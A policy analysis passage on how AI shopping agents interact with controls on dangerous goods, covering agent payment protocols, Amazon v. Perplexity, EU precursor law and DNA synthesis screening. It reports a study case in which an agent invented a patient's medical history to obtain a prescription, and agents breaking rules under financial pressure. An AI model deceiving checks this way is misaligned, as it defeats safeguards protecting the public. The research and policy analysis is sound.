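A doctor had to approve the sale, which on paper was a demanding outside control. It failed because the doctor relied on what the supposed patient declared. The seller's own check arguably worked as designed, because the seller required a prescription and a doctor had issued one. The seller had less reason to question the false statement because the prescription based on it was genuine.

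Checking the patient's health records might have exposed the lie, but a real patient with a new complaint often has nothing on record either. The lie would be harder to maintain in an in-person examination, but requiring one would remove much of the convenience of online medicine, which matters to people who live far from a clinic or find it hard to travel.

The agent could finish the order by itself because the researchers had switched on password-free payment. Requiring a password would probably not have stopped the purchase, because a user who wanted the precursor would presumably have entered one.

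This was one supervised case, so it gives no failure rate. Even if the researchers tried only once, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 3%. The study's ethics statement rules out interaction with third parties who hadn't consented, so it is unclear whether the doctor knew about the test. If the doctor did know, the case is poor evidence of how doctors treat ordinary patients, but it still shows what the agent would do. The published account ends with the payment, and a seller can sometimes cancel an order before sending it.

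Training the model differently may be part of the remedy. If the agent had passed the doctor's questions to the user, the user would have had to invent the answers, and both obstacles in the first row of the table would have returned. A developer can train an agent to do this without teaching it which goods are dangerous, because an agent should never make up a medical history, whatever the purchase. This seems easier than recognising a harmful purpose, and honest patients would need only a few seconds to answer for themselves. The training wouldn't restrain an open-weight model that somebody had altered, so the doctor's check would have to work without the agent's help when a buyer uses one.

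### Agents at a simulated checkout

Agents can also break rules under pressure to meet an innocent goal. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from ETH Zurich for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, studied agents that ran small businesses. Each agent had a budget, a browser and the job of making money.

The experiments had three phases. In the first, ordinary coordination failures between agents made businesses lose money, and many went bankrupt. The second examined which tools the agents used to recover the money. Financial pressure could change which tools they chose and how often, and the available options were often harmful, including activity on the dark web. The third used a simulated checkout to test how readily browser agents complete a transaction when the page hides its illicit context. The team ran the experiments on the models available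 when it submitted the paper, then repeated them in December 2026 with 16 newer ones. Two of these were "abliterated", meaning they had been edited to remove their refusals.

A model's judgement is a weak safeguard at checkout. The page normally shows only the items, an address and a total, so an agent that considers nothing else has little reason to stop. Most agents in the phone study completed most of their harmful tasks even though they could see the user's goal.

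The third phase used a simulated checkout with no pharmacist, fraud team or bank behind it, so it tested the agents and not the shops. The experiments also deal mainly with the agent's own misbehaviour, since the instruction was to make money and nobody asked for a crime. In practice, such misbehaviour could be hard to distinguish from misuse by the owner. An owner who would welcome a crime but would rather not ask for one could give the same instruction as an honest owner, and a seller would receive the same order from both.

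### How agents prove that they may pay

Payment companies are redesigning the checkout for agents, because ordinary card payments were designed for cardholders who place the order themselves. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes agents that pay with a saved card, a wallet or another delegated permission. Some ask a person to confirm at the end, while others are designed for "set and forget" purchasing, particularly for subscriptions, repeat orders and cheaper items.

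The largest schemes give shops and payment firms different kinds of proof.

| Scheme | How it works | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its messages to the shop | Visa's programme recognises this agent |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | The agent pays with a substitute card number tied to that agent | The cardholder allowed this agent to use the card |
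| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | The user signs a "mandate" for a basket of goods, or for conditions that the agent must meet | The user authorised a purchase of this kind |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | The agent gives the shop a payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount | The payment is within the permission the user gave |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone changes the signed record, the check fails. According to *Stablecoins in Agentic Commerce*, from the investor newsletter insights4vc, AP2 uses signed credentials to tie an agent's actions to an explicit human mandate, so that a shop doesn't have to rely on the model behaving predictably.

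Fortune (2026) describes a fuller version of the record. The agent's provider links the account, the agent and the task, then signs the result so that the shop and the payment service can verify it. The provider also keeps the user's original request and translates it into limits that other systems can enforce. For someone who only wants to look at shirts, the limits might allow a 15-minute search but no purchase and no transfer of buying power to another agent. The user approves these limits before the agent starts. If the translation is wrong, investigators can compare it with the original request.

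The Agentic Commerce Protocol leaves more of the process with the shop. Sellers keep their own back-end systems and payment processing, according to *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026). OpenAI went further in March 2026, when it moved away from checkout inside ChatGPT. It turned to apps and a Shopify integration that seem to give retailers more control over data, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). This is mildly good for preventing misuse, because a shop that runs its own checkout can ask for a licence or proof of age without waiting for an AI company to add the question.

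### Fraud against the user and misuse by the user

All four schemes are much better suited to protecting the user than to restraining them. They help show whether a stranger took over the agent, whether the agent exceeded its budget, and who should pay when something goes wrong.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) gives an example of the disputes that worry the industry. An agent has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page lists a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge but doesn't mention tax, so the agent can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. If it books and the bill is too high, the only record of the terms shown is the agent's own. Card-network rules now cover purchases by agents, and a signed mandate would at least settle what the customer had authorised.

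When the user intends harm, the order still passes every check in these schemes, because the card belongs to the buyer, the signature is genuine and the agent has followed its instructions. The payments industry often calls a signed mandate proof of the user's "intent", but "intent" here means what the user agreed to buy, not what they plan to do with it.

Deliberate misuse also doesn't produce the complaints that would alert shops and payment firms. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing payment systems will discipline careless agent companies, because shops and payment firms can refuse to deal with an agent that causes more returns or chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a customer disputes them). That argument is sensible for mistakes, but a buyer who wanted the goods doesn't dispute the charge, and the person they later injure was never a party to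 the sale. An agent could therefore place many dangerous orders and have very few chargebacks.

The same incentives affect who writes the rules. A 40-member industry body governs a standard that agents use to spend money, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026), and as of August the US government had issued no rules of its own. Companies that lose money to fraud have good reason to write strong rules against it, but they lose much less, if anything, when a correctly paid order leads to an injury. Rules about dangerous orders will therefore probably have to come from governments.

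Payment records could still help after a crime. A signed mandate makes it harder for a user to claim that the agent acted alone, and if the provider kept the user's original request, it could help the police establish what the user wanted.

Signed credentials could also help a shop check whether a buyer is eligible before the sale. A regulator could sign a licence, or a bank could confirm that a customer is an adult, and the agent could present this proof automatically. The shop would then have independent verification instead of a declaration, and an honest customer would barely notice the check. The payment schemes already include some of the technology, but a mandate proves that the user consented to a purchase, not that the buyer is eligible for restricted goods. A credential would also be only as reliable as the check made before it was issued, as was the case with the prescription.

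### Amazon v. Perplexity

Shops can treat agent orders differently only if they can recognise them. Sun and colleagues point out that automation is substantially harder to detect in phone apps than on websites, so a shop may depend on the agent to identify itself. Whether an agent has to do so is partly a legal question, and Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is the main American test case on this.

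Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it wouldn't authorise the company's AI products to use the store. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop the purchases while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The appeals court soon paused the order.

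On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order and sent the case back to the district court. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the customer's machine communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore found that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims.

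The ruling assessed Amazon's likely success on the evidence so far and doesn't give agents a general right to enter shops. It left open claims for breach of contract or of the store's terms of service. According to Retail Insight Network, the court expressly declined to set broader principles for AI agents. Shops can also still use technical means to block any agents they can detect, as far as the ruling is concerned.

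The outcome could also differ for an agent whose company contacts the shop directly. Muse, which runs on its own virtual computer, may be closer to that arrangement than Comet is. If later courts follow the same reasoning, developers will have a legal incentive to route agents through the customer's machine. Shops that want to apply extra checks to agents would then find it harder to tell agents' orders from the customer's own.

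As Cooley summarises it, Amazon's evidence of harm consisted of cybersecurity concerns, which the judges found unconvincing, and the risk that the assistant would not choose the best product or price. The dispute was not mainly about misuse by customers. A shop may have commercial reasons to keep agents out, and a company that expects its agents to be blocked has a reason not to identify them. Agent companies would probably be more willing to identify their agents if shops used the information to choose a suitable check and still accepted most orders.

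Even if a shop could identify every agent, simply barring them would do little to prevent a single dangerous purchase, because the buyer could still order by hand. Identifying agents is more useful when a shop wants to limit how many orders or reviews one person can submit, or to require evidence instead of declarations that an agent could invent. For the most dangerous goods, the shop should require that evidence from every buyer.

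*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes making identification compulsory. Agents that take economically significant actions would have to belong to a registered legal entity, called an A-corp, and show its credentials when they trade. Businesses would have to verify the credentials, much as banks verify their customers, and could share liability if they didn't. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system. People buying for themselves would face no new checks.

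Registration would make it easier to trace an agent to someone who can be held responsible. But exempting people leaves a large gap, because an agent that uses its owner's phone and saved card looks like its owner to the shop. Registration would mostly reach agents from companies that already know their customers, and miss the unmonitored agents that people run at home. A licence requirement avoids this gap because it covers both people and agents.

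## Legal restrictions on dangerous chemicals

Governments limited who may buy certain dangerous chemicals long before software could order them. Most of these chemicals are precursors, which have ordinary uses but can also be made into explosives, poisons or illegal drugs. These ordinary uses make a complete ban impractical. Drug precursors go into medicines, food additives, cosmetics, paints and fertilisers, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), and 56% of the chemicals that Europe produces go to other industries.

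Lawmakers restrict who can buy a chemical, at what concentration, or in what quantity. A concentration limit can work well when a weaker product is still good enough for household use but is much less useful to someone making a weapon. Limits on buyers leave the chemical available to industry and put the burden on private individuals, most of whom have harmless reasons for wanting it.

### How the European rules work

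EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, covers chemicals that people could use to make explosives. It bars the general public from restricted precursors above a set concentration. Reportable precursors stay on open sale, but sellers have to watch for suspicious purchases.

| Buyer | Restricted precursor | Reportable precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | No sale, unless the country issues licences and the buyer has one | Sale allowed |
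| Business or professional | Sale allowed after checks on identity, trade and intended use | Sale allowed |
| Duty to report suspicious purchases | Yes | Yes |

Each country decides whether to license members of the public or exclude them. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists the measures in 28 countries. Seventeen report a prohibition and eight report a licensing system, in some cases for only a few chemicals. The other three entries only cite the national law.

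Where licences exist, officials consider whether the applicant needs the chemical and has a legitimate use for it. They also consider whether a weaker or different product would do, and check the applicant's background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the EU, as the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) explains. Officials therefore make the hardest judgement before any purchase, and the seller only has to check the licence.

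Professional buyers don't need a licence, so the seller must check them. For each sale of a restricted precursor, the seller must ask for proof of identity from the customer's representative, the company's details and registration number, and the intended use. The seller must then assess whether that use fits the customer's trade, and keep the information for 18 months. For regular customers, the seller doesn't have to repeat the check within a year unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones.

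A seller can look up a customer's registration number independently, but relies on the customer to state the intended use. Comparing the stated use with the registered business makes a false explanation harder to invent, because it has to suit a real business.

Sellers and online marketplaces may refuse a suspicious transaction. They must report it, even if it was only an attempted purchase, within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious. Each country runs a contact point that takes reports at any hour.

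Reporting a dangerous buyer can reduce harm even when a refusal is easy to get round. When a model refuses a request, usually nobody else knows, and the user can try elsewhere. A seller who refuses a sale and reports the buyer gives the police a chance to act before the buyer finds another source. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a seller turns away 100 dangerous buyers and half would find another seller. If reports led the police to 30% of them in time, including 30% of those who would persist, 35 would succeed instead of 50.

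### What registration failed to do

The present law replaced one from 2013, which let countries choose between a ban, a licensing system and registration. Under registration, members of the public could buy certain chemicals if they identified themselves and the seller recorded the sale. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) concluded that registration did not deter or prevent criminals from acquiring precursors.

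A register helps investigators after an attack, but an attacker who expects to die has little reason to fear being identified. The fingerprint scans and signed payment mandates that companies are introducing for AI agents have the same weakness, though they may still deter a fraudster who hopes to carry on for years.

The Commission found other problems with the 2013 law. Businesses could buy chemicals they had no professional need for. Some sellers did not know the rules, and not every country inspected them systematically. Criminals reportedly looked for countries with more lenient restrictions or tried to buy online, where sellers did not always apply the law. Terrorists were also developing new recipes, partly to avoid the controls.

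The 2019 law responded to several of these failures. It dropped registration as an option, required sellers to ask businesses about the intended use, and gave online marketplaces a duty to report. Countries can still choose between banning and licensing, so the rules for private buyers are not fully uniform.

There is much less evidence on how well the current law works. The Commission held a public consultation on it between March and June 2025, and was still evaluating it that November. The consultation covered how effective the law had been and how serious the threat from alternative precursors was. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025) promised a proposal to revise the law in 2026, and the Commission's counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026 still described the review as under way. The finding that registration failed therefore applies to the old rules. It gives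 some support to the stricter approach that replaced them, but doesn't show that this approach has succeeded.

### Drug precursors and the chemicals that replace them

Drug producers provide the clearest example of substitution. EU law sorts listed drug precursors into four categories, according to their role in making drugs and the amount of legal trade. The strictest rules cover chemicals that contain the core molecule of a drug, while common bulk chemicals face lighter ones. Depending on the category, a company may need a licence or registration, secure premises, a responsible officer and records going back three years. It may also have to sell only to customers with their own licence or registration.

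Producers have responded with "designer precursors", which are chemically close to the listed substances but made solely to avoid the controls. They have no known legitimate use outside research. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* describes a rapid increase in them since the EU adopted its present rules in 2004.

Regulators who list substances one at a time always lag behind new ones. The EU's drugs agency assessed a group of precursors in 2025, and the resulting controls on nine of them applied from 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026). The controls came at least eight months after the assessments, not counting the time taken to notice the chemicals.

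In December 2025 the Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the two now in force, partly to reduce paperwork for companies and national authorities (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The proposal would ban designer precursors, with exceptions for legitimate research. In its impact assessment, the Commission favours controls on whole families of related chemicals because they make it harder for producers to find a related chemical that is still legal. In March 2024, members of the United Nations drug commission similarly voted to control several chemicals, even though nobody had yet detected most of them in use.

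The formula for the effective pass rate, q + (1 − q)s, helps to explain the appeal of this approach. Suppose, again with invented figures, that controls let through 5% of attempts to buy a listed precursor (q) and that 60% of blocked producers can switch to an unlisted one (s). The effective pass rate is 62%. Halving q to 2.5% lowers that rate by only one percentage point. If q stays at 5% but controls on whole families of chemicals cut s to 20%, the effective rate falls to 24%. This suggests that regulators should worry less about perfecting checks on listed chemicals when an unlisted one will do the same job.

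Two committees of the European Parliament backed an amended version of the proposed EU rules on drug precursors by 85 votes to four, with six abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). It would require online marketplaces to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing appears, and to report unauthorised sellers. Companies would also have to report suspicious transactions in unlisted precursors. Countries could temporarily restrict a new substance that posed a serious or imminent threat, and the Commission would have three months to assess whether the whole EU needed to act. Parliament still has to negotiate the amendments with EU governments.

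Drug producers are probably better than most violent attackers at replacing a restricted chemical with an unrestricted one. They work in groups, make the same product repeatedly and can pay for chemical expertise. Someone acting alone may have one recipe and little ability to adapt it. The rise of designer precursors therefore suggests that organised criminals can get around controls, but it is weaker evidence that controls on explosives precursors fail against individuals.

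### The lapsed American programme

The best-known American chemical security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, began in 2007. It was meant to stop terrorists from attacking chemical plants or stealing from them, and did not regulate what shops could sell to customers.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classed as high-risk roughly 3,200 of about 45,000 American facilities that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals. Those sites had to meet 18 security standards on matters such as fences, access and computer systems, and inspectors could order corrections. Murray (2023), who headed chemical security at CISA at the time, reports in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that inspectors carried out about 160 inspections a month and found security gaps in more than a third of them.

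CISA also compared the names of employees and unescorted visitors with the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. When Congress let the programme's authority expire in July 2023, CISA was checking about 9,000 names a month and continuously vetting about 500,000 people.

Three years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Security* (2026) that the vetting gap remained, and it recommended a voluntary replacement. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, did not agree with the recommendation. The number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, and the agency cut back most on-site assessments.

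It is hard to say how much security the country lost. While the vetting scheme ran, CISA identified more than ten people with possible terrorist ties. Murray argued that, at this rate, it would probably have found another in the first four months after the lapse. Her figures don't quite support that, because ten people in about eight years is one every nine or ten months, which gives about a one-in-three chance of finding someone in any four months. The chance would exceed one-half only if CISA had found about 17 or more people in total, or if the rate had risen by 2023. A match with the watchlist also doesn't show that the person was planning an attack.

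Even so, the vetting was cheap, at about $500,000 a year according to GAO, or roughly $4 million over eight years. It produced more than ten matches, so each cost less than $400,000. If even one match had kept a dangerous person away from a large chemical store, the scheme would almost certainly have been worth the money.

The lapse might have shown how well the whole programme worked, but CISA had not assessed the effects by June 2026. It also no longer kept the old programme data in a form GAO could readily review. CISA officials and the companies GAO interviewed regard the loss of vetting as a serious risk. They are well placed to judge, although CISA ran the programme and has an interest in its reputation.

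In the United States, federal law requires a licence or permit to acquire explosives. Shops must check identification, keep a log and limit quantities when they sell certain medicines that people can use to make illegal drugs. Some states add their own restrictions. For many other precursors, the federal government relies on voluntary programmes that teach shop staff to recognise and report suspicious purchases.

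The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine studied this system in their 2018 report *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals*. They found that federal controls focused less on retail, including online sales, than on earlier stages of the supply chain. They compared bans, licences and voluntary measures, but called for more rigorous analysis before the government chose between mandatory options. An AI agent buying for a private customer deals with a retailer, so the weaker focus on retail matters more for agents than the end of the facility programme does.

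### Whether the controls prevent attacks

Official evaluations measure availability better than they measure attacks. After the EU's 2013 law took effect, the amount of explosives precursors on the consumer market fell, and countries received more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. A study for the European Commission concluded that the law was effective overall in limiting public access to these chemicals. Yet the Commission found that terrorists had used homemade explosives in the vast majority of attacks in the EU, including several after the law took effect.

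More reports of suspicious purchases can mean that sellers have become more alert, that more criminals are trying to buy, or that honest customers are attracting more suspicion. A fall in supply to consumers is more encouraging, but most of the people who stopped buying were presumably harmless. The few who intend harm may be the most determined to find another source.

According to a petition on openPetition against the current EU law, there is no public evidence that the law has prevented a single attack, and it burdens students, teachers and hobby chemists. The complaint about the burden is reasonable, since harmless hobbyists lose access in countries that don't issue licences. The lack of public evidence is a weaker objection, because people who give up when they can't get the chemicals rarely tell anyone, and the police may keep the details of foiled plots secret.

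The question would be hard to settle even with complete attack statistics, because attacks are rare. If a country suffered 12 bombings in the three years before a law and six in the three years after, the drop could easily be due to chance. With no change in the underlying risk, a difference at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. The number of attacks also depends on policing and the popularity of terrorist movements, which change from year to year.

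Individual cases show more directly that reporting suspicious orders can work. In February 2011, the FBI arrested a student in Texas after a chemical supplier reported a suspicious order and a freight company separately raised concerns. He had already obtained other ingredients, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. The supplier's report started an investigation that probably prevented an attack, without the help of a licence requirement.

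A report helps only if someone follows it up in time. Some months before the July 2011 attacks in Norway, customs gave the country's security service the attacker's name in connection with a small purchase of chemicals. The service had not acted on the information when he killed 77 people. The official inquiry did not conclude that a quicker response would certainly have stopped him, but the case shows why the number of reports is a poor measure of success.

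An attacker who is prevented from making a bomb can also switch to a different kind of attack. The Commission's 2026 agenda notes that terrorists have turned to cheap methods such as knives and vehicles, while remaining interested in homemade explosives. It doesn't show that precursor controls caused the change. Knives and vehicles are easier to get and take less skill to use than homemade explosives, so some attackers would have chosen them even without the controls.

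Displacement doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit. Let d be the share of blocked bombers who switch to another method, and r the average harm of the substitute attack as a fraction of the harm the bomb would have done. The share of harm prevented is then

1 − d × r

If 80% of attackers switch methods and their attacks do a quarter as much harm, the control still prevents 80% of the harm. If the substitute attacks do just as much harm, it prevents only 20%. Both outcomes are possible, since a typical knife attack kills fewer people than a successful bomb in a crowd, but a lorry driver killed 86 people in Nice in 2016. The substitutes should be compared with the average attempted bombing, not the worst one. Many homemade bombs fail, which lowers that average and raises r.

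On balance, the evidence supports licences and prompt reporting more than it supports registration. The case for licences rests mostly on reasoning about how they work, since no official evaluation has measured how many attacks they prevent.

### Attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot

Two American cases from 2025 involved both a chatbot and materials bought for an explosion, but neither attacker is known to have used an agent to place orders.

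On 1 January 2025, a soldier shot himself and then blew up a rented vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, slightly injuring seven other people. The police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing. According to OpenAI, the chatbot gave him information that was already public and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. He went ahead despite the warnings, and the sellers of the goods he used did not stop him.

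In May 2025, a man died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four others. A federal criminal complaint cites records from an AI chat application he had used to research explosives. Prosecutors charged a second man with supplying him with large quantities of an explosives precursor, and those purchases also went through.

The published accounts of these attacks don't show that either man depended on the chatbots' answers. OpenAI's statement suggests that the Las Vegas attacker could have found the same material with a search engine, though a chatbot may have saved him time. Both men did, however, need to buy their materials. A stricter check at the point of sale might have delayed the Palm Springs attack or alerted the police, while a refusal by the chatbot would not have restricted access to the chemicals.

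That comparison only moderately favours outside controls for this kind of harm. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and they come from a list that includes only people who went ahead. Someone who gave up after a chatbot refused to help would not appear in a court document. The conversations could also have given the police an early warning if the host had recognised the danger and reported it.

### What changes when an agent places the order

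An agent can't give its user a clean criminal record or a genuine licence, so licence checks should still work well when buyers use agents, as long as the seller compares the document with the issuer's records.

An agent can more easily get past the seller's own suspicion. Warning signs can appear in the order, such as a quantity far beyond what the customer's trade would need, or in the customer's behaviour, such as an inability to explain what the product is for. An agent doesn't change the quantity the user wants, but it can answer a seller's questions fluently even if the user couldn't. In Sun and colleagues' prescription case, the agent invented a medical history without being asked to.

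Suppose that a seller would notice 30% of dangerous buyers from their orders and 40% from their behaviour, and that the two kinds of sign are independent. The seller would miss 42% of dangerous buyers (70% × 60%). If agents hid every behavioural sign, the seller would miss 70%, even though the law and the seller's diligence had not changed.

For many online sales, the loss would be much smaller. A seller using a web form already can't see whether a buyer is nervous, and a shop that asks no questions has no answers that could raise suspicion. Agents do the most damage to checks that involve a conversation, such as an email asking a business customer about the intended use. Sellers can adapt by relying more on registration numbers, past orders and delivery addresses, and by phoning the registered business when an answer matters.

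Agents could also make it easier to switch sellers after a failed order, because comparing shops is one of the things they do best. The least careful sellers would then matter more. The European Parliament committees' plan to make marketplaces verify sellers before letting them list drug precursors would help, because it doesn't depend on recognising the agent or the buyer's intention. A similar rule for explosives precursors would fit well in the Commission's revision of the law on those chemicals.

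The company running the agent may know more about a purchase than any seller, since it may have the user's stated purpose as well as the order. But the EU's duty to report explosives precursor transactions applies to sellers and online marketplaces. An AI company whose agent shops on other firms' websites is probably neither, so it may have no duty under this law to report a user who asks for help buying precursors for an attack.

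Extending the reporting duty to companies that provide AI agents would be worthwhile if it covered only requests that reveal an intention to hurt someone. Farmers, cleaners and chemistry teachers will ask agents to order precursors far more often than bombers will, so reporting every such request would flood the contact points with useless alerts. The narrower duty would miss users who didn't reveal their purpose, so the seller's licence check would still have to work without a report.

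## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA is the clearest case for control by the supplier, because every customer has to send the manufacturer the exact genetic sequence they want. A chemical seller knows much less and has to judge a buyer by the quantity ordered and the stated use.

A machine builds synthetic DNA from chemicals by following a sequence stored on a computer. Researchers order it online to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies. Suppliers measure an order's length in nucleotides, the units of DNA and the related molecule RNA. Biosecurity specialists use the term "sequences of concern" for sequences that come from dangerous pathogens or carry the instructions for a toxin.

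### What an order reveals

A DNA order contains useful information about both the product and the customer, as staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio note in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the think tank Institute for Progress. A supplier of any laboratory product could check the customer, but only a DNA supplier can also compare the product with a list of dangerous pathogens. Unlike pipettes, which almost any biology project could use, part of the smallpox virus would be needed for very few.

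Sentinel staff compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where someone could intervene and found none as promising. Engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic almost always requires synthetic DNA, whereas many other supplies matter for only a few pathogens. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make without specialist equipment, and only about 200 companies sell it.

These conclusions come from people whose employer funds screening projects, though they seem willing to change their minds. Monrad and colleagues (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening could become less robust as technology changes, and that Sentinel would then give it lower priority.

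An AI agent can invent a research project as easily as the agent in the prescription case invented a medical history, but a persuasive explanation doesn't change the DNA sequence that the supplier checks.

A supplier can't tell from the sequence why the customer wants it. A vaccine developer and an attacker may order the same piece of a virus. Refusing every match would block research that protects people from disease, so the supplier has to look at the customer as well.

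### From the order to the police

The first step is sequence screening, in which software compares the order with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and flags close matches. Many matches are false alarms, because harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with their dangerous relatives. Suppliers also disagree about what to flag. According to IFP, no government had issued a detailed enough standard as of June 2026, so suppliers used different databases. An industry consortium has tried to address this by sorting more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

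Customer screening establishes who is buying and whether they have a legitimate use. Reviewers look at the customer's institution, publications and any sanctions against them. This work is slow, and it has discouraged smaller suppliers from screening at all. In a study that IFP cites, AI-assisted screening cost $1.18 per customer, down from $14.04, and was at least as accurate as human review. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the cost of the check would fall from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%.

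If the software flags a sequence, the supplier asks the customer for more information about themselves and the project. The supplier should confirm the answers with the customer's institution. A shared credential would make this easier, because researchers would prove their legitimacy once and then show the credential to every supplier and to AI companies that restrict biological help.

A supplier that still has concerns can refuse the order and report the customer. Monrad and colleagues consider reporting to the police an increasingly crucial complement to refusals. Investigators can also use the supplier's records to trace a sequence to its buyer, even if nobody found the order suspicious at the time.

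### What NIST's tests measured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run monthly tests of sequence screening since August 2025, according to its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Each participating supplier labels 1,000 sequences "flag" or "no flag". It should flag 200 of them and clear another 200, and the remaining 600 don't count toward the score. Three partner organisations hand out the tests and send anonymised results to NIST.

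NIST reports two measures:

sensitivity = dangerous sequences flagged ÷ all dangerous sequences

accuracy = sequences labelled correctly ÷ all graded sequences

As of July 2026, the suppliers' median sensitivity was 0.9675, equivalent to missing six or seven of the 200 dangerous sequences. Their median accuracy was 0.9788, equivalent to eight or nine mistakes among the 400 graded sequences. If one supplier had both median scores, only about two of its mistakes would be false alarms, or about 1% of the 200 harmless sequences.

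To pass, a supplier needs a sensitivity above 0.95 but an accuracy of only 0.75. A supplier that barely met both thresholds would flag nearly 45% of the harmless sequences. NIST evidently considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm, which is reasonable, since a false alarm usually only takes up some staff time and delays the order.

Even so, false alarms determine how much work the staff have. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders, 1,000 of them contain a sequence of concern, and one of those 1,000 comes from a dangerous buyer. At the median scores, the software would flag about 970 of the 1,000 and about 10,000 harmless orders. Following up all 11,000 at $14.04 each would cost about $154,000, or 15 cents per order received. With AI assistance, the cost would fall to just over a cent per order received.

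Screening at this level is affordable. Finding one dangerous buyer among 11,000 flagged orders is harder, and the monthly tests don't measure how well suppliers do it. The suppliers also know they are taking a test, and those that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest. NIST built its original benchmark from sequences of 200 base pairs (a base pair is one nucleotide and its partner on the opposite strand). It is preparing a version with sequences of 50 base pairs, which carry less information and may be harder to classify.

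NIST's trial orders give a better idea of what suppliers do in practice. In June 2025, the agency ordered pieces of viral DNA to make reference material for diagnostic tests. The supplier flagged the order and required further checks on the customer. NIST then sent the same order to other suppliers. Suppliers followed up in some way on nine of twelve orders before providing the DNA, and filled the other three without any follow-up.

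Those three aren't necessarily failures. NIST gives three possible reasons: the supplier didn't screen the order, its screening classed the sequences as safe, or it found a sequence of concern but recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. The supplier made a mistake only if it didn't screen or if it classed a dangerous sequence as safe. NIST doesn't report how many orders each reason explains.

Twelve orders are also too few to give a precise rate. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share that led to follow-up would be about 47% to 91%. NIST was a legitimate customer, so supplying the DNA was the right decision. The exercise therefore tested whether suppliers notice a sequence and ask about it, but not whether they would turn away a dangerous buyer with a good explanation.

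In a 2024 academic exercise, however, most providers filled orders that they should have questioned. IFP reports that several unpublished studies involving industry and government also found screening inadequate across the industry. Their organisers withheld the details to avoid exposing weaknesses, so outsiders can't check the methods.

### Orders that nobody screens

A commonly quoted estimate is that about 20% of orders go unscreened, but this is rough because nobody publishes a worldwide count of orders. Screening looks much less common when counted by company. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify.

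Both figures could be right. Many of the major companies screen voluntarily, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes, and they presumably receive a large share of orders. Some suppliers may also screen without announcing it.

If the estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened is correct, those orders are a bigger problem than software errors. If dangerous orders go to the same suppliers as other orders, and suppliers refuse every dangerous order they flag, screening would stop about 77% of attempts (0.8 × 0.9675) and let through 23%. Perfect software would lower that only to 20%, while screening every order with today's software would lower it to about 3%.

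Those percentages are for a single attempt, and a blocked buyer may try another supplier. Let p be the chance that one order succeeds. Let r be the chance that a blocked order ends the plan, either because the police step in or because the buyer gives up. The chance that the buyer eventually succeeds is then

P = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)r)

The table uses NIST's median sensitivity, while the values of r are invented.

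| Orders screened | One attempt succeeds | Eventual success if r = 0 | Eventual success if r = 30% | Eventual success if r = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| 50% | 52% | 100% | 78% | 64% |
| 80% | 23% | 100% | 49% | 33% |
| 100% | 3% | 100% | 10% | 5% |

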